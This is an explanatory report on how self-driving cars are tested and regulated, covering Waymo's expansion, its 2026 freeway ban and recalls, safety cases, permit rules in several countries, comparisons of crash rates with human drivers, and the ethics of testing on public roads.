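Goedicke and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to share detailed data on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements through a trusted body. They reason that a situation that endangers one company's car endangers any other company's too, so if the company keeps it secret, its competitors have to discover it in traffic. They compare their proposal with the rules for medical devices, whose makers must report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to a public database.

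Near-crashes are much more common than crashes, so records of them can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. At Uber, records of safety drivers braking for jaywalkers might have done so.

NHTSA rejected a requirement to report near misses because of the extra work for companies, but the amount of work depends on which events they would have to report. The agency estimates that a crash report takes about two hours. At that rate, reporting every disengagement in Waymo's Phoenix study would have taken more than 58,000 hours, three times NHTSA's estimate for all crash reports from all companies in a year. Reporting only the 29 disengagements that led to a simulated contact would have taken 58 hours.

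A larger problem is that companies would have to define a near-crash. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by how many near-crashes they reported, those that looked hardest would appear the most dangerous, so all of them would have a reason to look less hard. Miles per disengagement had the same flaw. Recordings would be more useful than counts, because engineers can learn from them even if some companies share more than others. Companies treat this data as a competitive asset, so few are likely to share it unless the law requires them all to.

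Companies should share their mileage first, since they already record it and crash reports are of little use for comparisons without it. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring mileage by month and location, with separate figures for supervised and driverless driving. For near-crashes, companies could reasonably start by sharing the recordings of every disengagement that leads to contact in simulation. Because each company would run its own simulations, the trusted body should also check a random sample of the disengagements that the company considered harmless.

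## How developers and regulators decide when to widen testing

A test fleet's record covers only the roads, speeds and weather its cars have driven in, so a company that wants to serve a whole city has to send its cars into new conditions. Developers usually start with a few cars on mapped streets, at low speeds and in good weather, and then relax these limits in steps. The company alone decides when to take the next step in Arizona, while some steps in California also need the state's approval.

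### How small steps limit harm

The harm to expect from an undiscovered fault is roughly:

expected harm = miles driven × dangerous failures per mile × average harm per failure

A small fleet drives fewer miles. Mapped streets and good weather should make failures rarer. Low speeds make failures less severe and give the software and the safety driver more room to react. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², Uber's limit in Tempe, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, 29 metres from 45 mph and 60 metres from 65 mph.

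Developers can introduce new software in steps too. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes a serious crash every 500,000 miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. In a fleet of 4,500 cars, the fault would cause almost one serious crash a day. If the developer installed the update on only 50 cars, the fault would cause one about every 100 days.

A small rollout limits harm better than it reveals the fault. In two weeks, the 50 cars would drive 70,000 miles and have only a 13 percent chance of a crash from this fault. If the company took two weeks without a crash as proof of safety and updated every car, the first serious crash would probably follow within days. The company therefore has to look for milder signs of trouble, such as near misses, and compare them with its predictions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes extra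 monitoring of this kind during Waymo's rollouts.

### What earlier miles leave out

A self-driving car tested only on city streets has never merged at 65 mph or encountered a traffic break, in which a police car weaves across a motorway to slow the traffic behind it. More city miles won't show how the car handles either situation.

Ordinary testing may also include very little driving in which several hazards occur together. Suppose a company adds motorways to its ODD, and they make up 10 percent of its driving. If 30 percent of driving is at night and 5 percent is in rain, and these are all independent, only 0.15 percent of the miles will be on a wet motorway at night. In 25,000 miles of ordinary testing, the cars would drive about 38 miles in those conditions. If they didn't crash in those miles, the company could be 95 percent confident only that they crash less than about once every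 12 miles in such conditions. The company can deliberately test its cars on wet nights, or simulate them, but only once it realises that the combination matters.

A fleet's overall crash rate can stay low even if its cars crash much more often on one kind of road. If the cars crash five times as often per mile on motorways as on streets, but drive only 10 percent of their miles on motorways, their overall rate is just 40 percent higher than their rate on streets. If the street rate was well below the human rate, the overall rate could still be below it too. Developers and regulators therefore need separate figures for each new kind of road or weather.

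### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has widened its testing further than any other American developer. Its first driverless trip on public roads came in 2015, six years after testing began, according to Schwall and colleagues. The trip was in Austin, Texas. California had required a test driver in every car since September 2014, and could not issue driverless testing permits until April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo received the first permit that October.

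By then, Waymo was already testing without safety drivers near Phoenix, where it needed no permit. It opened a driverless service there to the general public in October 2020. In San Francisco, it also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. In August 2023 it got permission to charge for driverless rides there, and in June 2024 it began letting anyone book one.

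Waymo added freeways later. In January 2024, it began sending driverless cars onto Phoenix freeways with only its employees as passengers. It opened freeway rides to paying customers in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later, it was using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

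Carrying employees before customers protects customers but does little for bystanders, because once the safety driver is gone, a cyclist faces the same danger whoever the passenger is. The safeguards for bystanders at this stage are the small number of cars and the limits on where they drive.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Within a week, Waymo had stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order covered only California.

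Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo usually responds to safety concerns by saying that its cars crash far less often than people do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts this claim with the state's finding. The two could both be right, because most of Waymo's experience came from ordinary streets, and a low average crash rate there is little evidence of how its cars handle lane closures on a freeway. Road workers rely on cones to keep traffic away from them, so a car that ignores the cones puts them in serious danger even if it has not yet hit anyone.

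Waymo's gradual expansion limited the danger, since eight of its 13 areas had no freeway service. But Waymo had extended freeway service to the other five without solving the problem. Potter notes that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year over safety issues, which suggests that it resumed them too early or with an incomplete fix.

Waymo went back to an earlier stage of testing when it entered Germany. In *Servus München* (2026), published on 25 August, Waymo says that employees will first drive the cars manually to map Munich's streets. Trained specialists will then sit behind the wheel while the software drives, and Waymo hopes to open the service to the public towards the end of 2027. A month after the announcement, someone photographed one of the cars in a Munich tunnel with a safety driver on board (Herger, *First Waymo Spotted in Munich*, 2026).

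Returning to safety drivers in Munich makes sense for Waymo, even after more than 200 million driverless miles. Munich has trams, different road signs, and many junctions where traffic from the right has priority. Waymo's American record is good evidence that its cars can detect a pedestrian, but weak evidence that they will give way correctly at such a junction.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo reviews each new combination of software, vehicle and operating area before putting it into driverless service. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo list the 12 criteria the company uses.

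| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have identified hazards in the car and its operation, and reduced the larger ones |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and how much harm this could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it performs when other road users create a conflict, compared with a model of good human driving |
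| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | How reliably cars obey traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How cars behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Whether testing covers the situations most likely to cause serious injury |
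| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed and approved each remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend it if necessary |

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review. The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation, and an internal Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a limited release by excluding driving in dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage, allowing more miles in one city than in another, or installing the software gradually.

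The final judgment is partly qualitative because no formula combines the 12 results. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add such different risks into a single number. A poor result on one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, though they say that single events have blocked or restricted some releases.

Waymo (2025) says that no other self-driving company had published this much detail about its safety process. Its list of the kinds of evidence it considers lets outsiders ask whether any are missing. The list includes both traffic law and the risk of serious injury, so a review of freeway driving should have covered closed lanes.

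The paper doesn't give the targets, however. After the freeway suspension, outsiders couldn't tell whether the software had missed its target for closed lanes, had met a target that was too lenient, or had never been suitably tested. Each would need a different remedy. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks eventually, but say they must first settle which measures to use. Settling the measures first is reasonable for common standards, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish its own targets in the meantime.

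### Safety cases and who can inspect them

A safety case is meant to explain why test results show that a car is safe, which a list of results doesn't do by itself. It starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose a developer claims that its car will not endanger people working in a closed lane. The developer might divide this into three smaller claims: the car recognises cones and signs, it follows instructions from workers and police, and it stops safely if it can't tell which lane is open. Track tests could support the first claim, and recorded encounters with police could support the second. If the developer has tested the third only in simulation, a reviewer can see the gap and ask how well the simulator reproduces real roadworks.

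Waymo's safety case has a branch for each of the 12 criteria. Each branch must show that its criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can measure it. The people who write the case don't run the methods, which reduces the temptation to defend their own work, but they still work for Waymo.

California now requires outside review of a company's safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 subjects that the safety case must address, including the likely hazards, the testing process, remote assistance, and what the company does after a crash. Any outside experts who help with the review will be under contract to keep it confidential, according to the law firm Covington (2026). State officials and their consultants can therefore examine the safety case, but residents of the streets where the cars drive have no general right to read it.

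Even the officials may not see all the evidence, because the rules require a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence, not the underlying data. The department can request more information before it allows driverless operation. Covington also points out that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a company has to rule out. Without a definition, two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same safety case.

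### California's permits in late 2026

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to run a commercial service. The minimum mileage applies to each of the two testing phases, so an ordinary car must complete a total of 100,000 miles before it can enter commercial service. A heavy truck must complete a million miles, of which up to 800,000 can come from other states. A vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph or less needs only 10,000 miles per phase.

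When the company applies to test without a driver, it must also submit its crash and failure reports from the previous year. It must count every failure that made a safety driver take over, even if its simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. This removes one of the judgments that made California's old disengagement reports hard to compare.

Before widening its driverless testing, a company has to update its safety case and drive the extra 25,000 miles with safety drivers. The miles have to be "throughout the operational design domain", but the rule sets no minimum for the new part of it. A company that adds freeways could apparently do most of the driving on streets. The department could still reject the application, since it reviews the evidence as well as the total mileage.

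Local governments have less influence. A company must tell them which roads it will use for driverless tests, when, and with how many cars, but it doesn't need their consent.

California requires safety drivers to have a fairly clean driving record, with no at-fault injury crash in the past three years and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten. Their training must include practice in recovering from dangerous situations and match the driver's experience to the maturity of the software.

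These requirements cover safety drivers' skill better than their attention. Safety drivers must monitor the car, but the rules don't require a camera to check that they do, or a second person on board. A company that uses remote drivers has to describe how it will prevent fatigue. The section on safety drivers has no such requirement, although they can also become drowsy. Only safety drivers in heavy trucks have to follow limits on working hours.

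The department can shrink a company's fleet, require safety drivers in the cars again, close certain roads to them, or restrict their hours. It normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension, but it acts immediately against an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. A company can get a restriction lifted by showing how it has fixed the problem.

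The freeway order shows why these smaller measures are useful. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service may wait for overwhelming evidence before acting. The department had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, but it could take Waymo off the roads where the danger had appeared and let it keep driving on the others.

### The response to the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. By May 2026, NHTSA had done neither. Covington reports that NHTSA did not approve or comment on the assessments, and that companies tended to submit general descriptions. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would include independent assessments.

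NHTSA has acted in other ways, requiring crash reports since 2021. It can also investigate defects and order recalls. These powers can remove a fault from a whole fleet, as the Waymo recalls should, but NHTSA mostly uses them after the fault has appeared on the road. The NTSB wanted someone to examine a company's safeguards before a fault appeared.

Arizona did not adopt the application process that the NTSB recommended. When the legislature put the state's rules into law in 2021, it kept a system of self-certification. Before operating cars without a driver, a company must certify that they meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and can stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The state sets no minimum mileage, and no expert panel reviews the evidence. A company that keeps a safety driver in the car, as Uber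 did, doesn't have to submit even this certification.

California's compulsory applications and optional expert review come closest to what the NTSB wanted from Arizona. But the NTSB specifically asked for plans to deal with inattentive safety drivers, and California's rules are weak on that point.

The other two recommendations had less effect on current testing. The association of state licensing officials advises states to require testing permits, but it can't compel them. Uber sold its self-driving division to the developer Aurora in early 2021, so it no longer runs the programme that the NTSB told it to improve.

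### The United Kingdom, Germany and China

Britain lets companies test without a special permit if the car is roadworthy and insured and a person is ready to take control, either from inside the car or remotely. Under an official code of practice, they should prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. This gives bystanders more information than they get in California, but the code isn't binding.

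The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a stricter system for cars that drive without human supervision. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver's. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run pilots under the Act's permits for passenger services, which the government can suspend or withdraw. Waymo has applied for a licence to operate in London, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026).

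In 2021, Germany became the first European country to pass a law for driverless vehicles. Companies need a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority to test. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* reports that Volkswagen and Mobileye, among others, hold testing permits, mostly for Level 3 systems. For driverless technology, a qualified supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly. Waymo's plan to put specialists behind the wheel in Munich fits this rule.

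Regular driverless service in Germany needs two approvals, one from the federal authority for the vehicle and one from the state for the area where it will operate. A supervisor must still be able to switch the vehicle off remotely. The area approval lets local officials help decide whether their streets suit the technology, which California's notices do not.

China's national trial rules, also from 2021, require companies to test on a closed track first. City or provincial authorities then approve road tests on particular routes. Before carrying passengers in a trial service, a company must test on those routes for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres without a traffic violation or a crash for which its car was responsible. Driving 1,000 kilometres without such a crash gives 95 percent confidence only that the car has fewer than about one every 330 kilometres, so meeting the minimum is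 weak evidence of safety by itself.

Chinese cities can add their own steps. Beijing had companies move the safety driver from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back of the car, and finally to a remote control room. Most of the protection is lost at the first of these moves, because someone in another seat may be able to press a stop button but can't steer around a pedestrian.

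| Jurisdiction | Safety driver during tests | Evidence before the next stage | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Compulsory at first, and optional with a driverless permit | 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars, plus a safety case | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard |
| Arizona | Optional | The company's own certification before driverless operation | The state can stop a company, as it did Uber in 2018 |
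| US federal government | No general rule | Voluntary self-assessment | Recalls and defect investigations |
| United Kingdom | A person in or outside the car must be ready to take control | A voluntary code for trials, and official approval for driverless services | The government can suspend or withdraw permits |
| Germany | A supervisor must be on site | Separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area | Authorities can withdraw approvals |
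| China | Compulsory at first, with later steps set by each city | Track tests, then at least 240 hours or 1,000 km on the road before passenger trials | Local authorities can stop a trial |

### Light rules or prior approval

Supporters of light rules argue that delay can lead to deaths. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a rule that holds them back for a year means another year of more dangerous driving. Officials may also know less about the software than the engineers who wrote it. California excluded heavy trucks until 2026, and Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that driverless trucking advanced significantly in states such as Texas in the meantime.

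Arizona's experience partly supports this view. Waymo built its first driverless service there, and its supervised testing around Phoenix probably caused no more crashes than ordinary driving would have. But Arizona also let Uber test with one poorly supervised safety driver in each car. Under light rules, safety depends on how cautious each developer is, and the state may find out which developers are careless only after someone has been hurt.

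The argument from delay also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, and the tests are meant to determine whether they will be. Even if they will, that justifies a quick review rather than no review. A state could review a company's plans for supervising its safety drivers while the company is still testing on a closed track.

The main argument for requiring prior approval is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its cars are ready, because it profits from expanding early while many of the people it endangers have no stake in its success. An application also makes the company commit to specific safeguards. If Uber had promised Arizona that it would review videos of its drivers every week, an inspector could have checked whether it did.

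Critics can answer that approval may create false confidence. The required miles are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver, and reviewers depend on evidence that the company selects. California's permits didn't keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. However, Waymo began its public freeway service in November 2025, before the state required a safety case. The older rules missed a serious problem, but it is unclear whether the new ones would have caught it.

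Requiring approval can also delay improvements. Covington warns that companies may have to allow time for regulatory review when they change their operations or technology. In California, even a vehicle model with better sensors needs more test miles, while a major software rewrite may not. A rule based on the size of the risk would treat some software updates more strictly and some vehicle changes more leniently.

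The freeway order is a good argument for giving regulators strong powers after approval. It led Waymo to leave freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida too, where the California DMV has no authority. But the order came only after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, where workers may have been in their path.

To find such faults earlier, regulators could ask how often a car has encountered each new hazard, instead of relying on total miles. If a car had passed 300 varied lane closures with a safety driver and made no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that it would get fewer than about 1 in 100 similar closures wrong. For a fleet that passes hundreds of closures a day, that error rate might still be too high, and regulators could ask for more encounters before the safety drivers were removed.

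## Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers on most kinds of crash, though not yet on fatal ones. On city streets, they crash much less often per mile than human drivers do. The size of the difference depends heavily on which human benchmark researchers use, especially for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

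### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which American insurers fund, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The team took Waymo's crashes from federal reports and its mileage from the company. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates, totaling 222 billion miles, for the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them then.

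The main difficulty was deciding which of Waymo's crashes to count, because companies had to report many minor contacts that people would not report. The researchers therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted any crash that set off an airbag. They also counted crashes they were unsure about, which raised Waymo's total. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, 64 met this standard.

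| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer (66 to 83) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer (4 to 56) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer (36 to 87) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more (74% fewer to four times as many) |
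| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer (60 to 75) |

The interval in the last row comes from a short calculation. Waymo's rate divided by the human rate is 1.28 / 4.06, or about 0.32. To allow for chance, a statistician multiplies and divides this ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/64 + 1/901,525)) ≈ 1.28

where 64 and 901,525 are the two crash counts. (It is a coincidence that the result matches Waymo's crash rate.) The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.40, which means 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, so collecting more human data would hardly narrow the interval. The same formula gives the city intervals, and two crashes in Austin are plainly too few to show anything.

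Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and had 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. The study can't show whether pedestrians and cyclists were safer. Waymo's cars had one crash with a pedestrian, which is compatible with anything from 97 percent fewer such crashes to 69 percent more. They had three with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict.

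The researchers' judgments about the reports are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the main result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Its count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139, or 45 percent, of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. Across all companies, the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16 percent of rejected crashes. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes belonged in the count, its total would rise to about 113, still 44 percent below the human figure.

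### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It adds Atlanta to the four earlier cities. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human figure.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
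|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94) |

The reduction has held steady as the fleet has grown. Through the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 83 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Crash counts alone can be misleading. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because the cars were driving much further, even though the rate per mile fell.

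Waymo avoids the most injury crashes at junctions, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. It does worst in front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These make up almost half of its injury crashes, and the driverless car is usually the one hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes across all companies, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

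### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, to match how a fleet counts its own vehicles' crashes.

Next, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do 20 percent of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 60 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 4.4. If the fleet crashes 1.5 times per million miles, it has 66 percent fewer crashes than the adjusted benchmark but only 46 percent fewer than the unadjusted average.

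Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to its benchmark for injuries of any severity. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not adjust its benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag. The rate of under-reporting may vary from city to city.

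Together, these choices produce very different figures for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Under-reporting explains only a small part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive most.

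A rough check is to compare Waymo's latest record with the lower IIHS rates for human drivers:

- Waymo's rate of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, would be 55 percent below the human rate of 1.49.
- Its seven pedestrian crashes would compare with about 23 for human drivers, a reduction of 69 percent.
- Its nine cyclist crashes would compare with about 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

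This check disadvantages Waymo because the average for the whole urban area includes many suburbs where few people walk or cycle. Waymo's adjusted benchmark is probably more accurate. The overall reduction and the reduction for pedestrians remain even with the much less favourable benchmark, but the reduction for cyclists depends on the adjustment.

### Whether the miles are enough for a claim about deaths

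They are not, and Waymo itself says so. It includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not publish a separate comparison.

According to IIHS data, human-driven vehicles in the four cities were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one over the 50 million miles in the study, so it means little that Waymo's driverless cars were in none. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six. Waymo could be 95 percent confident that its cars had a lower fatal crash rate only if they had been in no more than one over that distance.

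Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without deaths would need. But Waymo drove those miles with many software versions, and a count of all fatal crashes, whoever caused them, would no longer be zero after the death in Dallas in August 2026.

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would be in four or five fatal crashes over a year at that pace, so any estimate of Waymo's fatal crash rate will stay imprecise for several years. In the meantime, Waymo points to simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include kinds of fatal crash that only software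 would cause.

### What critics dispute

The average driver is a low standard. Streetsblog (2026) called the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating that bar doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison with human drivers measures the change from today's traffic, and that nobody records how far sober, attentive people drive.

A rough calculation suggests that drunk driving alone can't explain Waymo's lower crash total in the IIHS study. If drunk drivers caused 30 percent of all crashes, about their share of traffic deaths, removing those crashes would cut the human total from 203 to 142. Waymo's total of 64 would still be 55 percent lower.

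*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars don't explain the difference.

Waymo supplies its own mileage and writes the descriptions of its crashes. Jang used a language model to judge from all companies' descriptions which crashes people would report to the police. The model classified 18 percent of airbag crashes and 46 percent of crashes with police involvement as ones people would not report, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbags or the police. The IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of text, although they checked the separate airbag field.

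Waymo's own comparison is less exposed to this problem because it takes injuries and airbags mainly from required fields on the federal form. Waymo also publishes a list of the reports it used, so outsiders can check its counts, though they can't check its mileage in the same way. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC is asking for claims data on how often crashes happen, what causes them and what they cost. The study of 25.3 million miles used claims, but Waymo staff took part in it.

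**Waymo may drive on easier roads.** *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparing crashes per mile isn't fair if the driving conditions differ. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has human mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for this directly. Waymo's adjustment for area corrects part of the problem but can't account for time of day. Neither comparison covers freeways, where California found Waymo's cars to be an imminent hazard in November 2026.

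**Many of the cars are empty.** Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 had no occupants who could be injured. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes that Jang examined, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. The share was 44 percent among occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars matter less when comparing injuries to bystanders, who are outside the car. Airbag crashes are also a useful check, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in those crashes is just as large.

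**Driving without passengers adds traffic and reduces the safety benefit of robotaxis.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If each mile with a passenger requires another without one, an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a 64 percent reduction per passenger mile, compared with someone driving their own car directly. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway, the robotaxi trip adds risk to the street.

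Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of data, not by "a single viral video". He is right about average crash rates, but a video can reveal a specific fault that the average hides, as the video of a Waymo at a police traffic break did.

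### Other companies and earlier tests

Waymo's record can't show how safe another company's cars are, because each company has its own software, sensors and rules for release. Cruise had 32 driverless crashes in San Francisco that met the IIHS standard. Human drivers in that area would be expected to have that many in about 13 million miles. Teoh and colleagues did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not calculate its crash rate.

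Jang compared the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes while turning across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison could help engineers find weaknesses, but a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

The available records also overrepresent successful developers. Uber and Cruise stopped testing after serious crashes, before either had a driverless record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo kept going and chose to publish its mileage. A new developer might turn out like any of the three, so Waymo's results are a poor guide to how dangerous that developer's first cars would be.

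The IIHS study's results are a poor guide even to Waymo's own early driverless cars, because about 80 percent of the miles in the study date from 2024. In 2021 and 2022, Waymo's cars drove only about 850,000 of those miles and had one crash that the study counted. Their true rate could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 6.5 crashes per million miles, so they may have been much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

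Waymo's later success doesn't settle whether the early risk was justified. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a large benefit to weigh against the harm from its tests. But it could not have known this result when it began testing, and a developer that takes reckless risks may still end up with an excellent car. The benefit also justifies only the risks that Waymo had to take to achieve it. If a second person in the car or more simulation would have produced the same software with less danger to bystanders, the crashes avoided later don't justify the extra danger.

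To support early deployment, Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars soon, when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, would prevent more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. That finding applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, so it can't justify a prototype's first road tests.

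## Whether bystanders may be exposed without their consent

Waymo's driverless record suggests that self-driving cars can make city streets safer, but it doesn't settle whether companies were entitled to put people at risk while finding that out. Stilgoe (2020) writes in *Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?* that the woman who died in Tempe "did not know that she was part of an experiment". No company can ask for consent from everyone its test cars will pass, so the dispute is over whether anything else can justify the risk.

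### The argument for permitting tests

The case for allowing tests without individual consent has four premises:

1. Self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers would save many lives.
2. Developers can't produce such cars without testing them on public roads.
3. A well-run test adds little to the risk that people already face in traffic.
4. Everyday traffic already exposes people to risk without asking them, often for trivial reasons.

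The conclusion also depends on the unstated moral principle that it is acceptable to impose a small risk on some people for a large benefit to others.

Developers can find many faults in simulation, so the second premise justifies only the road tests that nothing safer could replace. The third premise is true of only some companies. Waymo's supervised cars around Phoenix probably crashed less often than human drivers would have, while Uber relied on a single safety driver whom nobody was checking. The argument could therefore justify one company's tests but not another's on the same street.

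### Lives saved by early deployment

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) is the best-known attempt to quantify the first premise. It describes a computer model that compares yearly road deaths in futures with and without self-driving cars. The user must supply the assumptions, including how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and how safe they are at first and later.

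If people travel the same distance either way, the core of the calculation is:

lives saved per year = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

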